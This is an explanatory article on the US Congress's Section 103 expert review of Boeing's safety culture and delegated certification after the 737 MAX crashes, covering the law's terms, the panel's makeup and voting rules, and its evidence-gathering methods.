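# The Review of Boeing's Safety Culture Ordered by Congress, and Whether AI Developers Could Face One

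## Why did Congress order a review of Boeing's safety culture?

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the United States Congress ordered an outside review of the safety culture of Boeing, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer. Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk in its daily work. Congress required the review in Section 103 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, convened a panel of 24 experts in March 2023, and the panel reported in February 2024. It studied how Boeing's employees raise concerns and how their managers respond, and did not investigate particular accidents.

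Features specific to aviation partly determine whether a legislature could order a similar review of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most important feature is that Boeing does much of the regulator's certification work itself.

### Certification by the manufacturer's own employees

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval before it carries passengers, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. Type certification establishes that the design meets the safety rules. Production certification establishes that the factory can reproduce the design reliably. An airworthiness certificate attests that each finished aircraft conforms to the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA is responsible for all three, but since its creation in 1958 it has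 let manufacturers' employees and outside consultants do part of the work.

Federal officials relied on private persons to examine, test and inspect aircraft before the FAA existed. The practice dates back to at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the present system. In the 1940s the government set up programmes to appoint individual designees, and in the 1950s it began to delegate to whole companies. By 2005 there were four separate programmes for organisations, created piecemeal. The new rule replaced them with a single programme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA permits a company to perform certification tasks on the agency's behalf. The main reason was workload. The FAA cited a 1993 report that its certification work had grown five-fold in fifty years, and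 it argued that delegation would free its own staff for the most safety-critical matters.

The company that receives the permission is called the ODA holder. Its ODA unit is the group of two or more people who perform the delegated tasks, and each person in the group is a unit member. Boeing pays its unit members, but while they perform a delegated task they represent the FAA's Administrator and must act independently of Boeing.

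Suppose Boeing wants to reroute a hydraulic line inside a wing. A design team writes a report showing that the new routing meets the FAA's rules. A unit member, also a Boeing engineer, checks the report, perhaps watches a test, and signs a finding that the design complies. That signature counts as the FAA's. The same engineer may return to ordinary design work for Boeing the next day.

The FAA insisted in 2005 that this was not self-certification. It said that it had relaxed no safety requirement and could withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason. Of the 36 parties that commented on the draft rule, 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff. Several objectors pointed to earlier problems with designees, and more than one thought the FAA should spend its money on inspectors instead. The FAA's legal answer doesn't really address the worry, because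 an engineer whom a rule declares temporarily independent may still worry about the next pay review if withholding a signature delays a delivery.

Boeing received its ODA in 2009. Its unit had grown to over 1,000 people by the time the expert panel examined it, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Elias wrote in 2021 that the FAA's certification office in Seattle, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliner business, had about 40 employees. The two figures count different jobs in different years, but an office of that size could hardly repeat more than a small part of the unit's work.

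### The 737 MAX

The 737 received its type certificate in 1967, and Boeing has since certified new versions by amending that certificate rather than obtaining a new one. In 2012 it applied to certify the MAX, which had larger engines mounted further forward. The engines affected the aircraft's stability in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

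The aircraft carried two such sensors, but MCAS took data from only one of them on the two aircraft that crashed. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots trimmed it back up, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed it down again, and this cycle could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted.

Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, shortly after the MAX first flew. That September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. The FAA approved the aircraft in early 2017, and airlines began to receive it in May. Elias, citing an audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, writes that FAA officials did not see the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019.

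By then one MAX had crashed. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered a new procedure for pilots and left the fleet in service. In a risk analysis that November, the agency estimated that the MAX would have 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the level it considers acceptable, and that without new software about 15 MAX aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet. It judged that the pilot procedure would keep the risk down until July 2019. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again responded to a faulty sensor, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

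China and the European Union grounded the MAX at once, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on the bill it wrote in response, describes it as the longest worldwide grounding of an airliner in history.

### The inquiries of 2019 and 2020

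That committee had spent 18 months on its own investigation, with five hearings and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. In September 2020, its Democratic staff reached the harshest conclusions of any inquiry. They concluded that production pressure, economic motives and what they called a culture of concealment at Boeing had contributed to the flaws in the flight controls. They also concluded that conflicts of interest built into delegation had weakened the FAA's ability to oversee the company. Within weeks of the second crash, journalists had alleged that Boeing rushed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which entered service in early 2016.

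Some of the most concrete evidence of pressure comes from a survey of unit members that Boeing ran in 2016, after the FAA found signs of undue pressure on them. Boeing took over the certification of MCAS the same year. Almost 40% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 25% had felt it from outside their direct reporting line. These perceptions do not prove that anyone signed a bad finding because of pressure. But in November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action, citing five cases in which unit members alleged interference, conflicting duties or undue pressure.

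An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation was much less critical of the system. It concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective tool, and that a completely new type certification would not have produced a safer MAX. Elias reports that the committee still wanted unit members to be completely independent when acting for the FAA. In October 2019, a joint team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators had recommended checking whether Boeing's unit members faced undue pressure and could talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

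The inquiries disagreed about whether delegation had failed, but they largely agreed that the employees who did the delegated work needed more protection from their employer. Democrats on the House committee relied on their staff's report and Republicans on the expert reviews, and the two parties agreed on a single bill.

In January 2021, after Congress had voted, Boeing settled a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to a penalty of $243.6 million. The deception complicates the case against delegation, since a company that withholds information can mislead the FAA's own engineers as easily as the company employees who do delegated work for the agency. It does not weaken the case for examining the company's culture.

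The following month, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the process had gaps and the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its personnel were independent enough. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure Democrats (2021), Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, called the episode "a fundamental indictment of the shortcomings of that process".

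### From "delegate fully" to a review of the holder

Before the crashes, Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more to ODA holders. After a 2012 law, the FAA widened the range of tasks they could perform to include, for example, noise and emissions. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which became law on 5 October, went much further. It required the FAA to "delegate fully to the ODA holder each of the functions" in the holder's procedures manual, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The FAA could limit a function only after delegating it, and only if an inspection or other investigation led it to determine that safety and the public interest required the limit. It then had to work with the company towards restoring "full authority status".

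The company therefore held each function by default, and the FAA had to find a problem before it could take one back. If a holder asked, the FAA also had to lift existing limits that it rated as low or medium risk, unless it had documented concerns about the holder's current performance.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed 24 days after this became law. The clause shows how much confidence Congress then had in manufacturers, though it can't have caused the failures in the certification of the MAX, which the FAA had approved the year before. The 2020 Act removed the "delegate fully" wording and the duty to restore full authority. It also repealed a set of targets meant to speed up certification and required the FAA to audit every ODA unit at least once in seven years.

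Congress kept ODAs, and the FAA still prefers them to individual designees. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from an aviation trade association, describes a new FAA order that will eventually reduce the number of designees in favour of ODAs, because organisations are easier to manage. Since delegation would continue, much depended on how people inside Boeing behaved when safety conflicted with the schedule.

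### Safety culture and the safety management system

The psychologist James Reason gave the standard account of that behaviour in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He broke safety culture into five components, which both Boeing and the expert panel later adopted. To illustrate all five, suppose a mechanic drills a hole in the wrong place on a fuselage panel and notices the mistake at the end of a shift.

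In a reporting culture, the mechanic tells someone, because people there routinely report their own errors and near misses. Few will do that for long without a just culture, in which everyone knows what counts as an honest mistake and what counts as misconduct. The supervisor does not punish anyone for the bad hole, but would punish a mechanic who knowingly hid it. In a flexible culture, whoever knows most about a problem decides what to do, so a structures engineer decides whether the aircraft moves down the line, even if a manager with a delivery target would rather make that decision. In a learning culture, the factory traces the error to a worn drilling template the following week and replaces all the others like it. In an informed culture, managers know how often such errors happen and at which stations, so they have a chance to act before a defective panel leaves the building.

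In a passage that the panel reproduced in its report for the FAA, Reason observed that conversions to safety after a bad accident are often short-lived, and denied that a brush with disaster can produce a safety culture "ready-made". He thought that it grows slowly from practical measures that people keep applying.

Many of those measures belong to a safety management system (SMS), a company's formal procedures for finding, assessing and controlling safety risks and for checking that the controls work. Aviation regulators describe an SMS as resting on four pillars:

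- Safety policy sets out the company's commitments and names the people who answer for them.
- Safety risk management is the routine by which staff identify hazards, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and put controls in place.
- Safety assurance covers the audits and measurements that tell managers whether the controls are working.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

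A 2015 rule requires American airlines to run a safety management system (SMS), but in 2020 the system was still voluntary for manufacturers. Boeing was lukewarm at first, telling the FAA in 2009 that it embraced the principles but expected only small benefits for itself. In a 2015 settlement with the agency, Boeing pledged to carry out its SMS plan throughout its activities, and in 2020 the FAA accepted the SMS of Boeing's airliner business as meeting the relevant standards.

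That kind of acceptance doesn't establish whether a company has a good safety culture. An inspector can verify that a reporting channel exists and that staff have completed their training. But if employees expect to suffer for using the channel, they report few hazards through it, and the risk assessments and audits then rely on little data even though all the paperwork is in order.

In 2018 and 2019, Boeing's ODA carried out seven internal audits. It found no breach of the rules on undue pressure and concluded that the company had communicated its reporting procedures well. But in one audit it also noted a lack of confidence that reporting pressure would lead to a satisfactory outcome, or that the unit member who reported it would be protected. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warns in its safety manual that a company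 that meets every SMS requirement but lacks a positive safety culture "is likely to underperform".

On 29 September 2020, two weeks after the Democratic staff report came out, Democrats DeFazio and Rick Larsen and Republicans Sam Graves and Garret Graves introduced the House bill. It would have made an SMS compulsory for manufacturers and ordered an expert review of Boeing's ODA and safety culture. The committee approved it by voice vote the next day, without amendment. Congress included both measures in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which it attached to a large year-end spending bill. President Trump signed the bill on 27 December 2020, the month after the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again. Section 103 gave the FAA 30 days to convene the expert panel.

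## What did the law require, and what powers did it give the panel?

Section 103 fills about five pages of the spending bill that the U.S. Congress passed in December 2020. Most of those pages deal with who sits on the expert panel and how its members handle documents, and the subject of the review takes only a few lines. The panel had to examine:

- the extent to which the company's safety management processes "promote or foster" a safety culture consistent with the principles of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*;
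- how effectively the company instils "a commitment to safety above all other priorities" in the employees and contractors who support its delegated work;
- whether the company is capable of making reasonable decisions about that work, given its organisational structure, the requirements on its officers and employees, and its safety culture.

The FAA's Administrator could add any other matter whose review would serve the public interest in aviation safety.

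The only outside standard Congress named was ICAO's manual, in its fourth edition or a similar successor. Using it meant the panel didn't have to argue about what a good safety culture is, and Boeing could hardly object to a text from aviation's own international standards body. But the manual sets out principles without a threshold for meeting them, and Congress didn't set one either, so the panel had to decide for itself how large a shortfall to report as a deficiency.

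The sensible reading of the phrase about safety above all other priorities is that safety comes first when it conflicts with another goal. If an engineer's doubt about a part threatens a delivery date, the company resolves the doubt first, even if that makes the delivery late. No manufacturer could satisfy the phrase literally, because one that accepted no risk would never deliver an aircraft.

### From "has implemented" to "promote or foster"

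The House of Representatives had wanted the panel to answer a blunter question about culture. The bill that went to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020 would have had the panel judge the extent to which the company "has implemented a safety culture". The House kept those words when it passed the bill on 17 November, and the wording changed only in the final Act.

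Suppose a factory has a reporting hotline, regular training and a written safety policy, but its mechanics still don't report their mistakes. Under the House wording, the panel would have had to report that the company had largely failed to implement a safety culture, while under the final wording it could describe the hotline and the training as processes that promote one.

This change probably did little to weaken the review, even though the new wording looks softer. The law kept the questions about effectiveness and capability unchanged, and nobody can answer them from paperwork alone. The House phrase was also flawed, since "implemented" suggests that a company can install a culture much like a computer system, which James Reason had denied. In the same sentence, Congress corrected the manual's document number from 9589, as the House bill had it, to 9859.

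### A general law for one company

The review required by Section 103 covers "each holder" of an ODA for the design and production of transport airplanes. The section does not name Boeing, but Boeing is the only company that meets the definition of such a holder.

The FAA ordinarily defines transport airplanes broadly. According to its *Transport Airplanes*, the category includes aircraft with more than one engine that have over 19 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds, and many business jets weigh more than that. The Act's narrower definition, given in the U.S. Code, covers only airplanes designed for airlines and certified to seat at least 30 passengers, and versions of them that carry cargo or a mix of cargo and passengers. A maker of large business jets therefore falls outside the review. So does a company that makes only engines or components, because the ODA must cover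 the design and production of the whole aircraft.

Congress was open about which company it meant. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said in its report on the bill that the panel would review "The Boeing Company's ODA, safety culture, and capability to perform FAA-delegated functions". *Division V*, the Office of Senator Cantwell's summary of the final Act, uses the same words. In the text that went before the U.S. Congress (2020) on 21 December, a section on enforcing Boeing's 2015 settlement with the FAA also leaves out the company's name, identifying it only as the manufacturer that signed an agreement on 18 December 2015.

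Congress provided for one panel and one report, so the law's general wording could not extend the review to companies that entered the industry later, such as a new American airliner manufacturer, though general wording often has that effect in other laws.

### The 24 seats

Congress specified every seat on the panel. The table lists those requirements beside the organisations in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Membership Roster* (2023). The roster does not show which statutory seat each member filled, but their employers make it fairly clear.

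| Seats | Members the law required | Organisations, August 2023 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Representatives of NASA | NASA | Federal aerospace expertise outside the FAA |
| 3 | FAA certification staff, one with experience of overseeing airliner makers | FAA | The regulator |
| 2 | FAA staff who have overseen safety management systems | FAA | The regulator |
| 2 | Unions of the FAA's field engineers and safety inspectors | National Air Traffic Controllers Association; Professional Aviation Safety Specialists | The regulator's workforce |
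| 2 | Unions of workers who assemble and design airliners | International Association of Machinists, District 751; Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace | Boeing's workforce |
| 2 | Two different pilots' unions | Air Line Pilots Association; Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations | The people who fly the aircraft |
| 4 | Airline employees who help to run a safety management system | American Airlines; FedEx Express; Southwest Airlines; United Airlines | Boeing's customers |
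| 4 | Representatives of four ODA holders | Bell Textron; GE Aviation; Gulfstream; Pratt & Whitney | Companies with delegated powers of their own, including two of Boeing's engine suppliers |
| 2 | Independent experts with an aerospace or related degree and 20 years' experience | Massachusetts Institute of Technology; University of Southern California | Academic expertise |
| 1 | A lawyer who knows the duties of ODA holders | Obadal, Filler, MacLeod & Klein | Aviation law |

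Most members came from organisations with a continuing relationship with Boeing or the FAA. As a result, the panel had people who knew how delegated certification works in practice, including representatives of the unions whose members build and design Boeing's aircraft. It also had people who were judging a customer, a supplier or their own employer's work. One of the five FAA employees managed the agency's Boeing Certificate Management Office, so serious criticism of Boeing might also raise questions about his office's oversight.

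Boeing's management had no seat on the panel because the FAA gave the four seats for ODA holders to other companies. Congress had only expressed a preference that these four come from outside the airliner business, so the law did not rule Boeing out. Congress also did not reserve a seat for a specialist in safety culture. It required experience with safety management systems for six seats and technical or legal qualifications for three, and left the rest mostly to the organisations involved. NASA chose to send its manager for safety culture and human factors.

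The rules on conflicts of interest were light. The lawyer could not have worked for the company under review, or given it legal services, in the previous ten years, but no other member faced such a bar. All 24 members had to tell the FAA about financial interests that they, their spouses or their dependants held in companies that make airliners, or engines or major parts for them. Index funds did not count, but paid employment did, so the members from GE and Pratt & Whitney had to declare their own jobs. The bill from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure would have made the FAA post these disclosures online without names, but Congress dropped that requirement.

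The panel's composition also matters because confidence in the FAA was low. DeFazio told the House that in a recent survey of the agency's safety staff, 56% of those who worked on certification saw too much external influence on the FAA and believed it affected safety decisions. Congress dealt with the agency's problems in other sections of the Act, and the three questions in Section 103 concern only the company.

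### Ten members for a finding, eighteen for a recommendation

The panel could include a finding in its report only if at least 10 of its 24 members endorsed it. A recommendation needed at least 18.

Ten members, fewer than half of the panel, could put a finding into the report, so two opposed groups could each include findings that contradicted the other's. The six union representatives, two NASA members and two academics make ten, so together they could have recorded a problem even if every FAA, airline and manufacturer representative on the panel objected.

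The law required three quarters of the panel's 24 members, or 18, to endorse a recommendation. Any seven members could therefore block one by voting against it, abstaining or being absent.

A recommendation needed the votes of 18 of the 24 members, so any seven could block one. The five FAA employees and the two representatives of FAA unions could do so if they all acted together. The four airline members and the four members from other ODA holders could also block a recommendation unless at least two of them supported it. The representatives of Boeing's two unions needed five allies to block anything, and all six union members together would have been one short.

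These possibilities are theoretical. Section 103 did not require members to vote with their employers or with others in the same line of work. An airline that flies the 737 has a strong reason to want Boeing to be stricter, even if it also wants good relations with Boeing because it is waiting for its next aircraft. The FAA's managers and the unions that bargain with them also sometimes disagree.

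Still, the rule made it much easier to record a fault than to propose a remedy. One argument for this is that a recommendation endorsed by 18 members of such a mixed group is hard to dismiss as the opinion of Boeing's critics. But members might have to weaken a demanding proposal to win the last few endorsements, or leave a serious finding without any remedy.

The final Act made it harder for a minority of members to block a recommendation than the House bill would have. The House bill had the same voting thresholds but only 22 seats, so five members could have blocked a recommendation, and at least four of the eight airline and ODA-holder members would have had to support it for it to pass. The final Act added a lawyer and a representative of the union for design employees without raising the thresholds.

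### Access to premises, records and people

The panel could enter Boeing's premises to inspect records or for other purposes. It could inspect unredacted records held by Boeing or the FAA, regardless of any other law, if they were directly necessary for its work. It could also interview employees of both organisations.

At least 13 members, a majority of the whole panel, had to consider each action necessary and appropriate. On a strict reading, even a single interview needed the agreement of three more people than a finding did. A sensible panel would presumably approve a programme of interviews in one vote, but a minority could not follow a lead on its own.

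Congress added access to the company's unredacted records late in the legislative process. The House bill allowed the panel to enter the company's premises and inspect records there, but guaranteed unredacted access only to records the FAA held. This limit would have seriously weakened a review of culture. Suppose a unit member complains of pressure from a supervisor, and Boeing investigates and closes the complaint. The FAA may hold a short summary, while Boeing has the emails, interview notes and reasons for its decision. If Boeing could black out parts of that file, the panel would struggle to tell whether the investigation was fair.

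Congress told the panel to consider contractors who support Boeing's delegated work, but let it interview only employees of Boeing and the FAA. The panel could not demand entry to a supplier's factory or inspect records that only the supplier held. Section 103 also did not give the panel power to issue subpoenas or take evidence under oath.

### Confidential evidence, public report

Congress made this access conditional on strict confidentiality. Before joining, every member from outside the federal government had to sign an agreement with the FAA never to disclose non-public information from the review, except where required by law. Union representatives on the panel therefore could not tell their members at Boeing what they had read in the company's files. Existing law required federal employees to protect trade secrets.

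Boeing could mark a record as proprietary, but if the panel disagreed, an FAA employee who was not a political appointee would decide whether to withhold the information from the public. Safety information that companies or employees had volunteered to the FAA kept its existing protection from release under freedom-of-information law. This protection matters because people may stop volunteering reports if they expect them to be made public.

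Congress also exempted the panel from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings and open them to the public. Closed meetings may have helped employees and panel members speak freely, but they also meant that outsiders had to judge the conclusions largely from the report.

The law required much more openness for that report. The panel had to send it to Congress and the FAA at the same time, within 270 days of the panel's first meeting. Any member could attach a dissent, alone or with others. The FAA then had five days to publish the report and any dissents on its website, so it could not withhold an embarrassing report or spend months negotiating over it.

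The panel dissolved as soon as it submitted the report. It had no power to check whether the FAA had understood its recommendations, to comment on the agency's response, or to repeat its interviews at Boeing a year later.

### What the FAA had to do next

The panel addressed its recommendations to the FAA's Administrator, not to Boeing. After reviewing the findings, the Administrator could limit, suspend or terminate Boeing's ODA, and refuse to restore it until the company had made any corrections the FAA thought necessary.

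This added little to the agency's existing authority, which Section 103 expressly preserves. Congress made a bigger change elsewhere in the Act by removing the 2018 instruction to "delegate fully".

Boeing's unit was far too large for the FAA to take over all its work at short notice. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and retain certification staff, which DeFazio told the House would pay for about 100 people. Terminating the whole ODA was therefore a weak threat, and taking back particular tasks was a more credible one.

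Within six months of receiving the recommendations, the FAA also had to publish a detailed explanation for each one it disagreed with and send the explanations to Congress. If it believed that a recommendation wouldn't improve aviation safety, it had to say so in the explanation. For a report received in February 2024, the deadline was in August.

Within a year, by February 2025, the FAA had to report to Congress on four matters:

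- whether it had concluded that Boeing could perform all its delegated functions safely and reliably, and if not, what corrections it required and by when, or how far any investigation had got;
- its progress on each recommendation that it accepted;
- its procedures for focused oversight of Boeing's delegated work on new aircraft, new versions of existing ones, and production;
- its efforts to hire more engineers, inspectors and other experts for the offices that oversee the company.

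The judgement on Boeing's delegated functions is the most demanding of these. A regulator can describe progress on dozens of recommendations without saying whether it trusts the company, and Congress wanted the FAA to answer that question. But Congress set no penalty for a late or evasive answer, and it did not require the FAA to publish this report, although the FAA did have to publish its disagreements.

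Congress set a firmer requirement in Section 121 of the same Act, which covered the recommendations that earlier inquiries had made to the FAA after the two crashes. The FAA had to give an implementation plan and a schedule for each one it accepted, even in part. For the panel's recommendations, Section 103 required only the status of each one the FAA accepted. It required timelines only for the corrections that the FAA would require if it could not vouch for Boeing's delegated work.

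### No duty on Boeing, and no second review

Section 103 did not require Boeing to carry out the panel's recommendations or reply to them. If the panel advised a change in how Boeing handled employees' complaints, the FAA had to decide whether it agreed and, if so, use its other powers to persuade or compel the company to make the change. Boeing might well act on its own, but it would do so for commercial or reputational reasons, or because it feared what the FAA might do.

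Section 103 also sets no penalty for refusing to cooperate with the panel, although Congress included several penalties elsewhere in the Act. A manufacturer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for concealing safety-critical information, and up to $1 million for each aircraft it knowingly presents for an airworthiness certificate when the aircraft does not match the approved design. Supervisors who interfere with unit members also face civil penalties. If Boeing had refused an interview or withheld a file, the panel could realistically only have complained to the FAA or Congress and described the refusal in its report. That may have been enough to make Boeing cooperate, because the company depends on the FAA's permission to certify its own work.

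Congress did not provide for an outside panel to review the company's safety culture again. The House bill would have required the FAA to conduct a comprehensive review of every ODA holder that designs aircraft, engines or other equipment at least once every seven years, and to base it partly on the holder's safety culture. The reviewers would have checked whether people across the organisation followed its procedures manual and used its voluntary reporting system. The final Act kept a seven-year cycle, but for audits of ODA units. A single review is poorly suited to finding out whether an improvement has lasted, which was Reason's worry.

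### The panel of 2018

Congress had ordered a different expert panel on ODAs two years earlier, in the law that required full delegation. That provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Organization designation authorizations*, called for up to 20 members, each with at least five years' experience of the ODA programme. They had to represent ODA holders, manufacturers, safety experts and the FAA's unions.

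The main task Congress gave this panel was to survey companies that held or wanted an ODA about the FAA's certification and oversight, including "the timeliness and efficiency of the certification process". Section 103 instead called for scrutiny of the companies.

In 2020 Congress kept the earlier panel and also required it to examine a sample of ODA holders and identify the best ways to prevent undue pressure on unit members and protect their independence. The panel had to study how other regulated industries deal with pressure on employees and "perceived regulatory coziness", and look for ways unit members could raise technical concerns with FAA engineers without fear of reprisal.

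This revised mandate was stronger than Section 103 on one point. The FAA had to establish best practices for all ODA holders within 180 days of receiving the earlier panel's report. After at least 60 days of public comment, it had to require each holder to add them to its procedures manual where appropriate. ODA holders are legally required to perform their delegated functions according to that manual, so the panel's work could lead to obligations for Boeing and every other holder.

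## How did the panel examine Boeing, and how strong is its evidence?

The FAA had until 26 January 2021 to convene the expert panel, but the panel first met in the week of 1 March 2023, more than two years late, according to its report, *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel's 270-day deadline then fell on 26 November 2023. The FAA published the report on 26 February 2024, three months after that deadline and 1,156 days after the Act became law.

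### Two years of delay

Had every deadline been met, Congress would have received the report by late October 2021. At a hearing on 3 November that year, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, complained to Steve Dickson, then the FAA's Administrator, that the panel's work was overdue. She wanted its advice on whether the FAA should restrict Boeing's delegated authority. She also said she understood that a panel was already meeting, according to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Aviation Safety Reform* (2024). That conflicts with the panel's start date of March 2023, and she may have meant the other ODA panel, which Congress ordered in 2018.

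Dickson did not mention the panel in his opening remarks. The closest he came to explaining the delay was telling the senators that the Act contained more than 100 specific requirements. The panel's report doesn't explain the delay either. A heavy workload could account for some months, but it is a less convincing explanation for two years, because Congress had already specified every seat and the FAA mainly had to find people to fill them.

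The FAA named the panel's 24 members in a statement on 5 January 2023. Schuurman's *FAA review panel to judge Boeing's safety policy* quoted the agency's promise that they would convene "in the coming weeks" and finish in nine months.

The delay let the panel ask people how two changes at Boeing worked in practice. Boeing separated the management of its ODA from its design engineers in 2021 and created an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. A report in October 2021 would have come too early to examine either change.

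But the delay also made the panel's judgement harder to test. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which fills the space of an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 that Alaska Airlines was flying. The panel wrote that the quality problems that became public during its work had "amplified" its concerns. If it had reported in November 2023, readers could have treated the accident as a test of its judgement. Because it reported after the accident, they couldn't tell how far the accident had influenced the wording.

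### From statutory words to things to look for

The panel used its first meetings to decide what Section 103 meant. One of the three questions concerned the "effectiveness" of the "measures instituted" by Boeing to instil a commitment to safety. The panel used a dictionary definition of effectiveness, the degree to which something succeeds in producing a desired result. It took the desired result from Boeing's own policies, above all the company's safety management system (SMS) policy. It took "measures instituted" to mean both the actions Boeing had taken and the measurements Boeing used to check whether those actions had worked.

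The panel looked for what Boeing said it wanted, what it had done to achieve it, and how it knew whether it had succeeded. For example, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, in 2019. The aim was for employees to report their concerns, and the portal was the action. A useful measurement might be the share of employees who trust the portal, or how long they wait for an answer to a report. The number of people who had heard a presentation about Speak Up would not, alone, show that the portal was effective.

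This method let the panel judge Boeing against the company's own words, which seems fair. But in August 2023, during the review, Boeing replaced the phrase "we make safety our top priority" in its policy with "safety is our foundation".

The panel's other standards were not quite consistent. It based its evaluation partly on an FAA description of SMS, under which a company manages safety "with the same level of priority" as its other core business processes. Congress had asked about a stronger commitment, to safety "above all other priorities." The panel did not reconcile the two, though it conceded that regulators may find a phrase like "highest priority" hard to put into practice.

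The panel also measured Boeing against ICAO's manual, FAA and NASA material on safety culture, and its members' own experience. That experience was valuable because someone who runs an airline's safety management system knows what a working one looks like, but an outsider cannot check or repeat a comparison based on it.

The panel required Boeing to prove that it was committed to a good safety culture, was embedding its SMS and ran the ODA effectively. This is reasonable for a company that certifies its own products on a regulator's behalf, because it has to qualify for the privilege and holds most of the records. The panel's best-known judgement is that the documents, survey responses and interviews "did not provide objective evidence" of a foundational commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions. Given that burden of proof, the judgement means Boeing had failed to prove the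 commitment, which is a weaker claim than that the commitment did not exist.

The panel credited Boeing with starting efforts and establishing programmes, and described gaps in them. Senator Tammy Duckworth overstated these findings at a hearing in April 2024, when she said that the panel appeared to have identified "the utter absence of an effective safety culture" at Boeing (Senate Commerce Committee, *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2025).

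### Documents, surveys and interviews

The whole panel met for at least two hours a week for almost a year, with co-chairs from the FAA and the aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney. Three teams did most of the detailed work.

One team read documents from Boeing, which supplied more than 4,000 pages. The team analysed over 100 procedures and policies, and from these picked out 41 documents that defined the company's procedures, technical guidance and organisational structure. Najmedin Meshkati, a professor at the University of Southern California and a member of the panel, told The Air Current, an aviation news publication, that the depth of analysis in the report was "unprecedented". The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX had collected far more material, an estimated 600,000 pages.

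The kind of documents the panel reviewed matters more than the number, because a manual shows what Boeing told its employees to do but not whether they did it. In its report for the FAA, the panel described policies, procedures, manuals and presentations, and did not mention emails or the files of individual complaints. Congress had given the panel access to unredacted records, which could have included such files.

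A second team studied seven surveys. Boeing had run some, and two unions had run the others: the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), whose members assemble the aircraft, and the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA). The panel conducted none of the surveys itself, although The Air Current reported that it had. The team sorted the responses into positive and negative for each question in the Act, and concentrated on what it called "sentiments and nuances". Javier de Luis, a panel member who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said there were thousands of responses. The panel did not publish the surveys' questions, dates or response rates.

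The panel also relied on surveys from organisations with an interest in the results. Boeing has a reason to advertise progress, while the unions bargain with Boeing and may gain from publicising discontent. An official from each union sat on the panel. Because these interests conflict, it would be strong evidence if the company's surveys and the unions' surveys agreed. But in the two findings where the panel identified the surveys it relied on, it named only the unions' surveys.

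The remaining team conducted more than 250 interviews over 11 weeks, each lasting at least an hour. It spoke to employees at six Boeing sites or online, from production workers to senior executives and a board member. De Luis told the Senate Commerce Committee that the panel had interviewed 250 Boeing employees, but the panel's own total includes FAA staff, and it did not publish how many interviews were with each organisation.

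The panel did ask some questions consistently. De Luis said that members asked in every interview which safety metric the person was working towards, and that the question baffled people. The team wrote its criteria for evaluating the answers only after the interviews had ended. Researchers often do this when they don't know in advance what people will tell them, but they may then choose criteria to fit impressions they have already formed. A common safeguard is to have two people classify the same answers separately and compare the results. The panel did not report any such check.

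Analysts from the FAA's ODA office helped the panel interpret the interviews and surveys, even though the panel was also judging the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Their involvement does not seem to have shielded the FAA, since the panel addressed nine of its 53 recommendations wholly or partly to the agency.

### Boeing's influence on the evidence

The U.S. Congress required the panel's members to sign a confidentiality agreement only with the FAA, but they also signed one with Boeing. Boeing had a legitimate interest in secrecy because the panel included its customers and suppliers, but the FAA agreement already protected that interest. The second agreement gave members a duty of confidentiality directly to the company they were judging.

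The two agreements also made it harder for members to use assistants, so members had to do much of the reading themselves. Because the agreements kept proprietary information out of the report, readers cannot inspect most of the documents the panel relied on.

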